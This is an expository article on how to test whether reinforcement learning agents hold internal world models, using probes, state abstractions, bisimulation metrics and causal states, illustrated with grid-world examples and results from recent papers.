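# Inspecting the world models of reinforcement learning agents with state abstraction and bisimulation metrics

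## Agents, latent states and internal world models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most agents today use neural networks, which convert what the agent observes into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute an action from them. Looking at the activations directly doesn't show whether they contain a world model, which is information about the environment that could be used to predict the rewards and next states that actions lead to. One way to look for a world model is to calculate from the environment itself how similar any two situations are, then check whether the agent's activations in those situations are similar to the same degree.

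### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The standard definition, given in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), has five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward function $R(s,a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, given the present state, earlier history adds no information about what comes next.

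Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, trained agents in a 3×3 grid. The agent occupies one square and faces in some direction. It can move forward or rotate, and it earns 1 for reaching the centre square and 0 otherwise. Each observation also includes a superfluous feature, which takes one of five values at random and affects neither the reward nor the agent's movement. For illustration, we can treat this feature as the colour of the walls and assume that the agent is a robot that can face four ways, that it rotates a quarter-turn clockwise at a time, and that the run ends at the centre. The eight outer squares and four headings then give 32 possible situations before the run ends, and the five wall colours turn these into 160 states.

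A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives, for each state, the probability of each action. To compare policies one needs the return, the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ after that. The two fit together as

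$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ stand for the values under the best possible policy.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot on the middle square of the top row, facing down, has $V^* = 1$, because one step forward brings the reward. If it faces right, it must rotate first, so the value is 0.9. If it faces up, it must rotate twice, so the value is 0.81. A robot in the top left corner, facing right, must move forward, rotate and move forward again, so its value is also 0.81. These last two states have the same value even though the robot is on different squares and the best action differs (rotate in the first, move forward in the second). Values depend on the dynamics but don't preserve most of the information about them, so an agent that knows the value of every state may still be unable to predict the next state.

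### From observations to latent states

An agent usually receives an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself. Because an observation may show only part of the situation, designers feed the network the last few observations together or use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. In either case, the part of the network called the encoder maps an observation, or a history of them, to a vector of activations called the latent state. Another part computes an action or a value from this vector. Albers and colleagues count the activations in every hidden layer as such a representation, so a single agent has several representations to inspect.

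Good encoders discard irrelevant information. Albers and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to fight fires in a residential area and finds that the colour of the houses makes no difference. It will then map two observations that differ only in house colour to the same activation pattern, so the colour can no longer influence what it does. In the grid world, an encoder that discarded all irrelevant differences would reduce 160 states to 32 latent states. Echchahed and Castro point out that a latent space with too much information slows learning, while one with too little makes the best policy unreachable. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an encoder ends up with exactly the right distinctions.

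### Explicit and implicit world models

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that its uses include predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. The predictive sense is the relevant one for comparing a world model with an environment's rewards and transitions.

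Some agents have an explicit world model, a component trained to predict what follows an action. Zhu distinguishes models that predict the next observation from those that predict the next latent state. MuZero, for example, uses its model to search through possible futures before it moves. Model-free agents have no such component. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate action values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates state values. If a model-free agent has a world model at all, it is an implicit one that arose as a by-product of training.

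There is a mathematical reason to expect this in sufficiently versatile agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as part of its input, where goals can be sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals. They assume that for each such goal its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. They then question the agent, so to speak, by offering it either-or goals. Whichever alternative it sets out to achieve, the choice gives away which one is likelier to succeed, and enough choices pin down the transition probabilities. Write $p$ for the true probability of some transition and $\hat{p}$ for the estimate that comes out. The gap between them is bounded:

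$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\; p\,(1-p)}$$

The error is at most 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time, if the agent is optimal on goals with up to 51 sub-goals. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed some goals completely.

However, the proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully. Richens and colleagues also prove that short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the very next step, need not learn the transitions, because a policy can be optimal for such goals without revealing anything about the transitions. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, like the grid robot, so one has to inspect such an agent to find out whether it has learned a world model.

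### Four things an inspector might find

At a minimum, someone inspecting the grid robot's network could hope to find that it distinguishes the right states. The five colour versions of one position and heading would give the same activations, and different positions or headings would give different ones. This tests only how the network sorts situations, so a network could pass by assigning an arbitrary code to each of the 32 situations. Those codes would not show that a step forward from the top left corner leads to the middle of the top row.

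Finding that the activations contain information about the dynamics would be a further discovery. Inspectors usually look for such information with a probe, a small model they train to predict some fact from the activations. However, a probe can learn the fact by itself. A powerful probe trained to predict the next square from the 32 arbitrary codes will do so perfectly, but the knowledge of which square comes next will be in the probe. Richens and colleagues likewise note that, with such methods, the world model could be in the agent, in the probe or in both jointly.

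*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions to rule out trivial cases. The map from the network's activations to the proposed world model must be simple, for instance linear. An equally simple map from the raw input must fail, since otherwise the information was already in the data. An equally simple map from the network's output must also fail, since otherwise the task itself required the network to carry the information. The definition covers only how the network represents the current state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A probe for what happens next therefore needs at least as much caution.

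A network can also encode information that it never uses. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two blocks, where the first contains a perfect model of the world but the later layers read only the second. In a high-dimensional network, it is not very surprising if a linear map can recover some fact that the network ignores. To test whether the agent uses the information, the inspector has to intervene, for example by rewriting the activations to encode a different heading and checking whether the robot then acts as if it faced that way. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) uses both probes and interventions on two explicit world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which had learned to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes approximately recovered the state of the game, and interventions confirmed that the models used it.

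A robot may use its knowledge without ever predicting what will happen. "From here, forward leads to the centre" can work as a reflex. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They probe the network for concepts that a plan would need, watch plans form and change inside it, then alter the plans and check that the behaviour changes with them. A model-free agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban met that standard. This shows that a network can compute predicted futures without a component built for the purpose, which a successful probe alone would not have established.

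A recent experiment shows how easily one of these findings can be mistaken for another. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied the critic of a PPO agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In Crafter the agent can mine a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments just before the agent first collected a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases. Its values also matched the game's rules in 87.67% of cases in a similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and in 99.31% of cases in a test comparing ripe and unripe plants.

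Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. Their results rule out the cruder explanation that seeing a diamond is enough to raise the value. But they edited the agent's input and measured one output number, and in every test state for the diamond, the reward was a single action away. A critic that had learned only that a diamond plus a pickaxe means reward soon would pass just as well as one with information about the next state. The experiment is good evidence that the critic distinguishes the right states and that its values respond to the distinction, but it doesn't show whether the critic predicts future states.

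### Why look inside

The agent has no memory, and the same experiment suggests that its critic uses the inventory to estimate how far the game has progressed. Each of Crafter's 22 achievements gives its main reward only once per game, so a full inventory usually means that little reward remains. Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late moments of 10,000 games. In 89.1% of the games, the late inventory lowered the predicted value in both the early and the late scene. Using the inventory this way is sensible, but it can mislead the critic, which typically values a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe less than the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. Such an error is the closest a value function comes to a false belief, and achievement scores would not reveal it.

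Inspection can also help to explain and predict an agent's behaviour. In 69.0% of its games, the agent deliberately ended the game by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the predicted value was negative in about 72% of cases. Lava ends the game without a penalty, whereas a slow death from thirst or hunger brings a series of small penalties. This suggests that the agent will do the same whenever little reward remains and losses are imminent. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared. The main practical motive for this line of work is probably to predict what agents will do in situations that no test has covered.

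Naderi and colleagues argue that an agent making more consequential decisions could misjudge a situation badly if it gave too much weight to a rule of thumb, and that probing might reveal the rule beforehand. Richens and colleagues note that several proposals for safe AI need an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment, for example to check a plan before anyone carries it out. Their theorem suggests that this model could be extracted from the agent itself, since a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one.

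Some alignment researchers argue that full access to an advanced AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. They reason that the things people care about are abstract and far removed from raw sensor readings, which makes them very hard to specify as a target. Someone who could read the concepts in the AI's world model could state the target in those terms and build or train a system around it. These researchers expect the concepts to be readable because they think efficient abstractions are largely a feature of the world itself, so different learners should converge on them. They do not assume that an AI with human-like concepts would also have human-like goals.

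One objection to matching activations with an abstraction is that a single AI can hold several models of the same physical situation, which divide it into different parts and carry different weights. More than one of these models may roughly fit a human concept, and training may have left out other useful ones. Even the grid robot could represent its position both as a square on the grid and as the number of actions left before it reaches the centre. An inspector who correctly identified the representation of squares still would not know which of the two the robot uses to steer. The objection implies that inspectors need to consider how a network learned its concepts as well as search the finished network for good ones.

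### From pictures to measurements

For years, researchers inspected agents mostly by looking at images such as saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the agent's input. A common way to make one is to blur a small region, record how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used such maps to see what strong players of Atari games attend to and whether they decide for the right reasons. But a highlighted region does not necessarily show what an agent has learned. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, a map may highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) mirrored the brick pattern in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the highlighting did not carry over to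 the tunnel's new place. They also collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence behind only three. Some later work, including *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tries to make the use of these maps more systematic.

t-SNE plots latent states, which are high-dimensional vectors, as points on a plane in a way that tends to keep near neighbours together. The plots can show, for example, whether the five colour versions of a grid position form a single cluster. Albers and colleagues used such plots as supporting evidence, but comparing two agents, or one agent at two stages of training, requires a person to look from picture to picture and judge what has changed using knowledge of the domain. They therefore wanted a numerical measure, which required a standard independent of the network.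 They used the bisimulation metric, a distance between states that depends only on the rewards and transitions that follow from them.

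## State abstractions and bisimulation metrics

A distance between states has to start from a rule for when two states count as the same, and a state abstraction groups states by such a rule. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ that maps each environment state to an abstract state. In its example, an agent is in a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. Only progress along the hallway affects how soon the agent gets out, so $\phi$ can keep the agent's row and drop its position within the row. All the squares in a row then become one abstract state, which is enough to predict the agent's next row but not its exact square.

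An encoder performs a similar abstraction when it maps several states to one latent state. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that in deep reinforcement learning, the study of state abstraction begins to merge with the study of learned features. An inspector can therefore ask which abstraction, if any, an encoder has learned, but must first choose what merged states should have in common.

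### Five ways to group states

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the rules that earlier researchers had proposed into five types, from the finest grouping to the coarsest. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each type preserves and whether an agent that can't tell merged states apart can still find the best policy. They consider both planning, where the agent calculates a policy from a known model, and Q-learning, where it estimates action values from experience. The table also gives the number of groups each rule produces in the grid robot's world, leaving out the end state and assuming that the robot stays where it is when it drives into an outer wall.

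| Abstraction | What merged states share | Groups in the grid | Best policy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each group, for every action | 8 | Planning and Q-learning both find it |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Action values under every policy that treats merged states alike | 8 | Planning and Q-learning both find it |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Optimal action values | 8 | Planning and Q-learning both find it |
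| $a^*$-irrelevance | The best action and its value | 7 | Planning finds it; Q-learning's estimates may never settle, but the actions they favour are the best ones |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | The best action | 2 | Planning and Q-learning can both miss it |

Removing the wall colour leaves 32 combinations of square and heading. Bisimulation merges these into eight groups of four, because turning the whole grid by a quarter-turn changes nothing that affects the reward. For example, a robot at the middle of the top row, facing down, is equivalent to one at the middle of the right-hand column, facing left. "Forward" and "rotate" are relative to the robot's heading, so each action has corresponding consequences in both places. An inspector who expected 32 distinct activation patterns could mistake this correct simplification for a defect.

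The $a^*$ rule merges one more pair of situations, the middle of the top row facing left and the top left corner facing up. In both, the robot's best action is to rotate, with a value of 0.729. Driving forward would take the robot into the corner in the first case and leave it against the wall in the second, but the rule depends only on the best action and its value. The $\pi^*$ rule merges many more situations, leaving only two groups, one where the robot should drive forward and one where it should rotate.

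The $\pi^*$ rule can lead a planner to choose the worse route. Suppose a corridor forks, and each branch leads to a room with a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 10 in the left room and 1 in the right room, and the right branch also gives 0.1 on the way. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so the rule merges them. A planner using the merged states treats both branches as leading to the same place, so it turns right for the extra 0.1. The $a^*$ rule would have kept the rooms separate because their values differ.

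For anyone looking for a world model, the important distinction is between model-irrelevance and $Q^*$-irrelevance. The two coincide in the grid, but they differ in a tiny environment with only one action. State $p$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. State $q$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to state $r$, which gives a reward of 10/9 (about 1.11) and ends the run. With a discount of 0.9, the value of $q$ is $0.9 \times 10/9 = 1$, the same as the value of $p$. A $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction merges $p$ and $q$, although the reward comes immediately in $p$ and only after a delay in $q$. An agent whose latent states followed that abstraction would estimate values perfectly, but nobody could predict the next reward or state from its latent state.

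### When two states are bisimilar

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where it serves to establish that two systems behave alike. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used a closely related idea to shrink decision problems, giving an algorithm that splits the states into as few groups as the dynamics allow. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, then gave the definition that later work on reinforcement learning builds on. A grouping of the states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

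$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s'|t,a)$$

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. A bisimulation always exists, even though the definition looks circular because the groups and the test for which states belong together depend on each other. For example, putting each state in its own group trivially meets the definition. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which merges all the states that can be merged.

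One can find it by starting with all states in a single group and splitting groups only when necessary. In the example with $p$, $q$ and $r$, the rewards are 1, 0 and 10/9, and the end state's reward is 0. Splitting by reward puts $p$ and $r$ in groups of their own and leaves $q$ with the end state. But $q$ leads to $r$'s group and the end state doesn't, so these two must be split as well. Every group then has one state, so the procedure stops. In the grid, the first split isolates the situations where the robot faces the centre from an adjacent square, because driving forward gives a reward only there. The next split separates situations by whether one action can lead to those, and later splits continue backwards from the reward in the same way.

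Givan and colleagues show that an optimal policy for the reduced problem gives an optimal policy for the original one. In the grid, one can work out what to do in each of the eight groups, then apply the answer to all 160 states. Unlike the coarser rules, bisimulation also guarantees that the current group and the action determine the probabilities of the next group, so knowing the exact state would not improve the prediction.

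The drawback of this definition is that it requires exact equality. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) illustrates this with four states and one action. States $s$ and $t$ both give no reward and may lead to state $v$, which gives a small reward, or to state $u$, which gives none. If $s$ leads to $v$ with a slightly different probability than $t$ does, they are not bisimilar, however small the difference and the reward. Since the probabilities in a model are often estimated from data, a rounding error can separate states that are the same for practical purposes.

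One remedy is to allow a margin of error. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstractions simplify nothing when no two situations are exactly alike. They study abstractions that merge states with similar optimal values, or with similar rewards and transitions. But a margin still only determines whether two states are similar enough to merge. A numerical distance between states is more useful for comparison with activation vectors, which can be more or less far apart.

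### From a grouping to a distance

The bisimulation metric supplies that number. Ferns and colleagues replace the demand for equal rewards with the difference between the rewards, and the demand for equal probabilities with a distance between the two distributions over next states. Written without the weights that they put on the two parts, the metric is the function $d$ that satisfies

$$d(s,t) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\big) \Big]$$

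for all pairs of states. The maximum means that a single action with different consequences is enough to push two states apart.

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric and explain as a transport problem. Think of one distribution as piles of sand lying on the states and the other as holes to be filled. Moving sand from state $u$ to state $v$ costs $d(u,v)$ per unit, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to fill the holes:

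$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{u,v} \lambda(u,v)\, d(u,v)$$

Here $\lambda(u,v)$ is the amount of sand moved from $u$ to $v$. The amounts leaving each $u$ must add up to $P(u)$, and the amounts arriving at each $v$ must add up to $Q(v)$.

The total variation distance, a simpler measure of how two distributions differ, would work less well here. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability at each state. If one state leads to a red room and another to a blue room that is otherwise identical, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is zero because moving probability between bisimilar states adds nothing to it. More generally, Ferns and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when both distributions give the same probability to every group of states at distance zero from each other. This is the requirement in the definition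 of bisimulation, and it ensures that $d(s,t) = 0$ exactly when $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar.

Applying total variation to the groups instead of the single states solves the problem of the coloured rooms. Ferns and colleagues also tested this version on a 5×5 grid with five actions, merging states within a chosen tolerance. With heavy discounting, the two metrics gave similar results. When later rewards counted for more, the total variation version jumped from merging no states to merging all of them, probably because it treats any two states that aren't bisimilar as equally far apart when it compares where actions lead. However, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

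The formula for $d$ contains $d$ on both sides, so one calculates it by starting with a guess, such as zero for every pair of states, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. To see why this works, take two guesses that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any pair of states. The reward differences are the same for both. Because a transport plan moves exactly one unit of probability, the average distance it moves probability differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two guesses, and so does the minimum over plans. The discount multiplies this difference by $\gamma$, and taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge it. After one round, the guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.

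Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating the calculation from any starting guess leads to the same function, the only one the calculation leaves unchanged. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the result in this form. The original proof by Ferns and colleagues instead let the distances grow from zero until they reached the smallest function that satisfies the equation. A follow-up, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), used the shrinking gap between guesses to prove that the solution is unique.

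In another small example, a goal state $g$ pays 1 at every step for ever and a dead end $z$ pays 0 for ever. State $x$ pays nothing and leads to $g$ for certain. State $y$ also pays nothing, but leads to $g$ with probability 0.8 and to $z$ with probability 0.2. There is one action, and the discount is again 0.9. For the goal and the dead end, the equation reads

$$d(g,z) = 1 + 0.9\, d(g,z)$$

so $d(g,z) = 10$. Starting from zero, the guesses run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and after 44 rounds the error is below 0.1.

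To turn the distribution after $x$ into the one after $y$, one has to move 0.2 of the probability from $g$ to $z$, a distance of 10. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 2, and

$$d(x,y) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$$

The values are $V(x) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and $V(y) = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$, so the distance is exactly the difference in value. This need not be so. For the states $p$ and $q$, the end state is at distance 10/9 from $r$, and hence

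$$d(p,q) = |1 - 0| + 0.9 \times \tfrac{10}{9} = 2$$

although their values are equal. The value function adds rewards up, so a reward now and a larger one later can balance, whereas the metric counts the difference at each step and lets nothing cancel. The distance can therefore be larger than the difference in value, but never smaller.

Distances reported in different papers may be on different scales. Ferns and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and suggest multiplying the reward difference by $1-\gamma$ so that no distance exceeds 1. With this scaling, $d(g,z)$ is 1 and $d(x,y)$ is 0.18. The scaling doesn't change the ratios between distances, which matter for a comparison with activations.

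### Distances under one policy

The maximum over actions includes actions that a competent agent would never take. Partly for this reason, and partly because the full metric is expensive to compute, Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a version tied to one policy $\pi$. Write $R^\pi(s)$ for the average reward in $s$ when the policy chooses the action, and $P^\pi(\cdot|s)$ for the resulting distribution over next states. The policy-specific bisimulation metric is then the solution of

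$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R^\pi(s) - R^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot|s),\, P^\pi(\cdot|t)\big)$$

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) restates Castro's theorem that exactly one function solves this equation. Authors don't always distinguish the two metrics. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), for instance, gives the formula with a fixed policy but credits it to Ferns and colleagues, whose formula takes the maximum over actions.

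The difference can be large. Suppose a step forward from either of two squares leads to the goal $g$, while a step sideways leads to $g$ from one square and to the dead end $z$ from the other. The full metric puts the squares at a distance of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, but for a policy that always steps forward, the policy-specific distance is zero. An agent could represent the two squares differently because of the dead end, and score badly against the policy-specific metric because its representation contains information that its own behaviour doesn't require.

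The policy-specific metric also doesn't record which action the policy takes. If turning left in one state and turning right in another lead to the same rewards, the distance between the states is zero. The metric can also assign a positive distance to bisimilar states. Suppose a suboptimal policy drives forward in a red room and rotates in an otherwise identical blue room. If these actions lead to different rewards, $d^\pi$ is above zero, even though the same rewards are available in both rooms. In the extreme case, a grid robot that only rotates never receives a reward, so all the distances are zero.

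Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the difference between the full metric and the policy-specific one. They treat the environment as an open system, which receives actions and outputs observations. Connecting a policy to it produces a closed system, which runs without input. The full metric compares states of the open system, and the policy-specific metric compares states of the closed one. Only the open system contains information about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and that information is a large part of what people usually mean by a model of the environment.

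### Mirror images

Bisimulation compares "left" in one state with "left" in the other, so it does not account for symmetries that swap the actions. For example, from a square just to the left of the goal, "right" leads to $g$ and "left" leads to $z$, while from a square just to the right of the goal, the directions are reversed. Both squares have a value of 9, but each action leads to $g$ from one square and $z$ from the other. The bisimulation distance between the squares is therefore $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, as large as if one of them offered no way to reach the goal.

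Lax bisimulation removes the requirement that the actions have the same name. It starts from a distance between pairs of a state and an action,

$$d\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) = |R(s,a) - R(t,b)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,b)\big)$$

and then looks for the best counterpart of each action in the other state. The distance between the states is that of the worst-matched action:

$$D_H(s,t) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \min_b d\big((s,a),(t,b)\big),\; \max_b \min_a d\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) \Big\}$$

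When "left" is matched to "right", the distance between the squares on either side of the goal is zero. Rosas (2026) observes in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that such symmetries are common, and gives walking as an example. The command "move the free leg forward" applies to the right leg when the left foot is on the ground, and to the left leg when the right foot is.

An MDP homomorphism is a related construction that maps one decision problem to a smaller one and may translate the actions differently in each state. Rosas compares it with ordinary bisimulation in three small test environments. Ordinary bisimulation merges no state-action pairs in any of them, but the homomorphism merges some in all three. In Four Rooms, where an agent walks through rooms joined by doorways, 95.2% of the 1,664 pairs remain after merging. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers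 passengers, 33.3% of 3,006 remain, and in DoorKey, where it must fetch a key before it can open a door, 20.1% of 1,165 remain. A researcher who used only ordinary bisimulation could therefore wrongly conclude that these environments have no structure worth learning.

Whether relabelling is needed depends on how the designer describes the actions. The grid robot's quarter-turned positions are bisimilar without relabelling because the robot steers relative to its own heading. If it moved by compass directions, "south" would reach the centre from one side and "west" from another, so the positions would no longer be bisimilar without relabelling. Relabelling also cannot merge all states that look symmetrical. At the middle of the top row, facing left and facing right are mirror images, but their values are 0.729 and 0.9 respectively, because the robot turns only clockwise.

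A network can't merge such states completely. If the latent state that feeds the policy were identical on both sides of the goal, the agent would act identically on both sides and be wrong on one of them, so the network must encode the side somewhere. An agent that has learned the symmetry would probably represent "next to the goal" in a shared way and the side separately. Neither the ordinary distance nor the lax one would then fit the whole vector of activations.

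### Dynamics that never affect the reward

In the four-state example of Ferns and colleagues, all four states would be bisimilar, whatever the transition probabilities, if state $v$ did not give a small reward. All states are likewise bisimilar in any environment where all rewards are equal. If $d$ is zero for every pair of states, the right-hand side of the equation for $d$ is also zero, because the rewards do not differ and moving probability between states adds no distance. Since the equation has only one solution, this zero distance is the bisimulation metric.

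A robot might move through a museum with a complicated floor plan, one-way doors and lifts, and never receive a reward. An encoder that maps every room to the same vector then fits the metric exactly, while one that preserves the entire floor plan does not. The problem is less extreme where some rewards differ, but it remains, because two states have a positive distance only if some sequence of actions can eventually lead from them to different rewards. The metric is used to discard irrelevant details such as wall colour, but it gives no way to separate them from facts about the environment that would matter under another reward.

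Bisimulation distances also depend on the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every distance by ten. Raising only the reward at one goal moves states apart if they differ in their access to that goal, even though the doors and corridors stay the same. The bisimulation metric therefore describes an environment together with a task. An agent can match the metric without knowing the parts of the environment that are irrelevant to its task or, if the task is trivial enough, without knowing anything about the environment.

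The framework of Zhang and colleagues suggests a way to loosen the dependence on reward. They define an abstraction by two conditions. The encoder $\phi$ must allow a transition function $T$ on the latent states such that, for every state $s$, action $a$ and latent state $z'$,

$$T\big(z' \mid \phi(s),a\big) = \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z'} P(s'|s,a)$$

and it must be possible to recover the output of the environment in $s$ from $\phi(s)$ alone. If the output is the reward, these conditions describe a model-irrelevance abstraction. But the output can be anything that the environment gives out, including the whole observation. In the museum, if each room has a different picture on the wall and the output is the picture, no two rooms can share a latent state.

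An abstraction that preserves the whole observation must keep every visible detail, including the colour of the walls in the grid, even if that colour changes at random from one step to the next. Choosing an output therefore means deciding in advance what an agent ought to know. An abstraction that preserves only the reward may keep too little information to reveal a model of the environment, while one that preserves the observation may include details that no sensible agent would learn.

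### Histories and causal states

All the definitions so far compare states, but an agent often can't tell which state it is in. Consider two sealed machines that, after a short delay, either give a reward of 1 at every step forever or never give any reward, with equal probability. The outcome is drawn at random immediately in the first machine and at the last moment in the second. An outside observer can't tell the machines apart, but the first passes through a hidden state where reward is already either certain or impossible, while the second's outcome stays open until the end. With two steps before the result appears, the bisimulation distance between their starting states is $0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.05$.

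Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, which does treat the two machines as the same. Two states are trace equivalent if, for any sequence of actions, they give every sequence of observations the same probability. The paper shows that the relationship between the two criteria depends on how much of the state the agent can observe and in what way. A bisimulation metric calculated from hidden states can therefore separate states that the agent cannot tell apart, and an inspector who used it would fault the encoder for not representing information that the agent could not obtain.

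The solution is to compare histories, the sequences of observations and actions up to the present. A history contains all the information the agent has received, and the next history is the current one with an action and an observation added. One can therefore treat each history as a state, use the expected reward after that history, and apply the definitions of bisimulation and the metric otherwise unchanged. But histories keep getting longer and never recur, so a rule for merging them is necessary.

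Causal states are the result of one such rule. The term comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much a process must remember about its past to generate its future. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if, for every sequence of future actions,

$$P(\text{future observations} \mid h, \text{actions}) = P(\text{future observations} \mid h', \text{actions})$$

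where the observations include any rewards. No coarser grouping of histories predicts the future as well as the full history does. Causal states also come with their own dynamics. If two histories give the same predictions now, they will still do so after the same action and the same new observation, so the current causal state, the action and the observation determine the next causal state.

Suppose a lamp at the start of a corridor shows whether the reward is to the left or right of a junction at the far end. Halfway along, the agent sees the same bare walls whatever the lamp showed, so an encoder that uses only the current image has to merge the two cases. They are different causal states, because walking to the end and turning left brings a reward in only one of them. A recurrent network can retain the difference, and comparing its latent states with the causal states would show whether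 it does.

Causal states can differ from the groups that reward-based bisimulation forms. Suppose the corridor's walls are red throughout some runs and blue throughout others, and the colour never affects the reward. Causal states include the colour, because having seen it makes the colour of the next image predictable. Bisimulation on histories, with only the reward as output, leaves it out. If the colour instead changes at random at every step, past colours don't help predict future ones, so causal states leave it out too. Causal states are therefore a better standard than preserving the whole current observation, because they keep what helps predict the future and omit momentary noise.

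*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Calandra and colleagues, 2026) turns the reward-based criterion for histories into a training objective. The latent state should contain all the information needed to predict the current reward, and it should be as informative as the full history for predicting the next latent state. It does not have to predict the next observation, so it can leave out moving backgrounds and other distractions. But if all rewards are equal, a latent state that never changes meets both requirements, which is the same problem as in the museum example.

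### How much an agent needs to keep

Even where the rewards do distinguish states, an agent can act optimally with much less information than bisimulation preserves. Rosas studies this question for abstractions that can blur states and actions by degrees. For an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the optimal values, calculated within an abstraction, he proves a bound of the form

$$\max_s |\hat{V}(s) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big[\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big]$$

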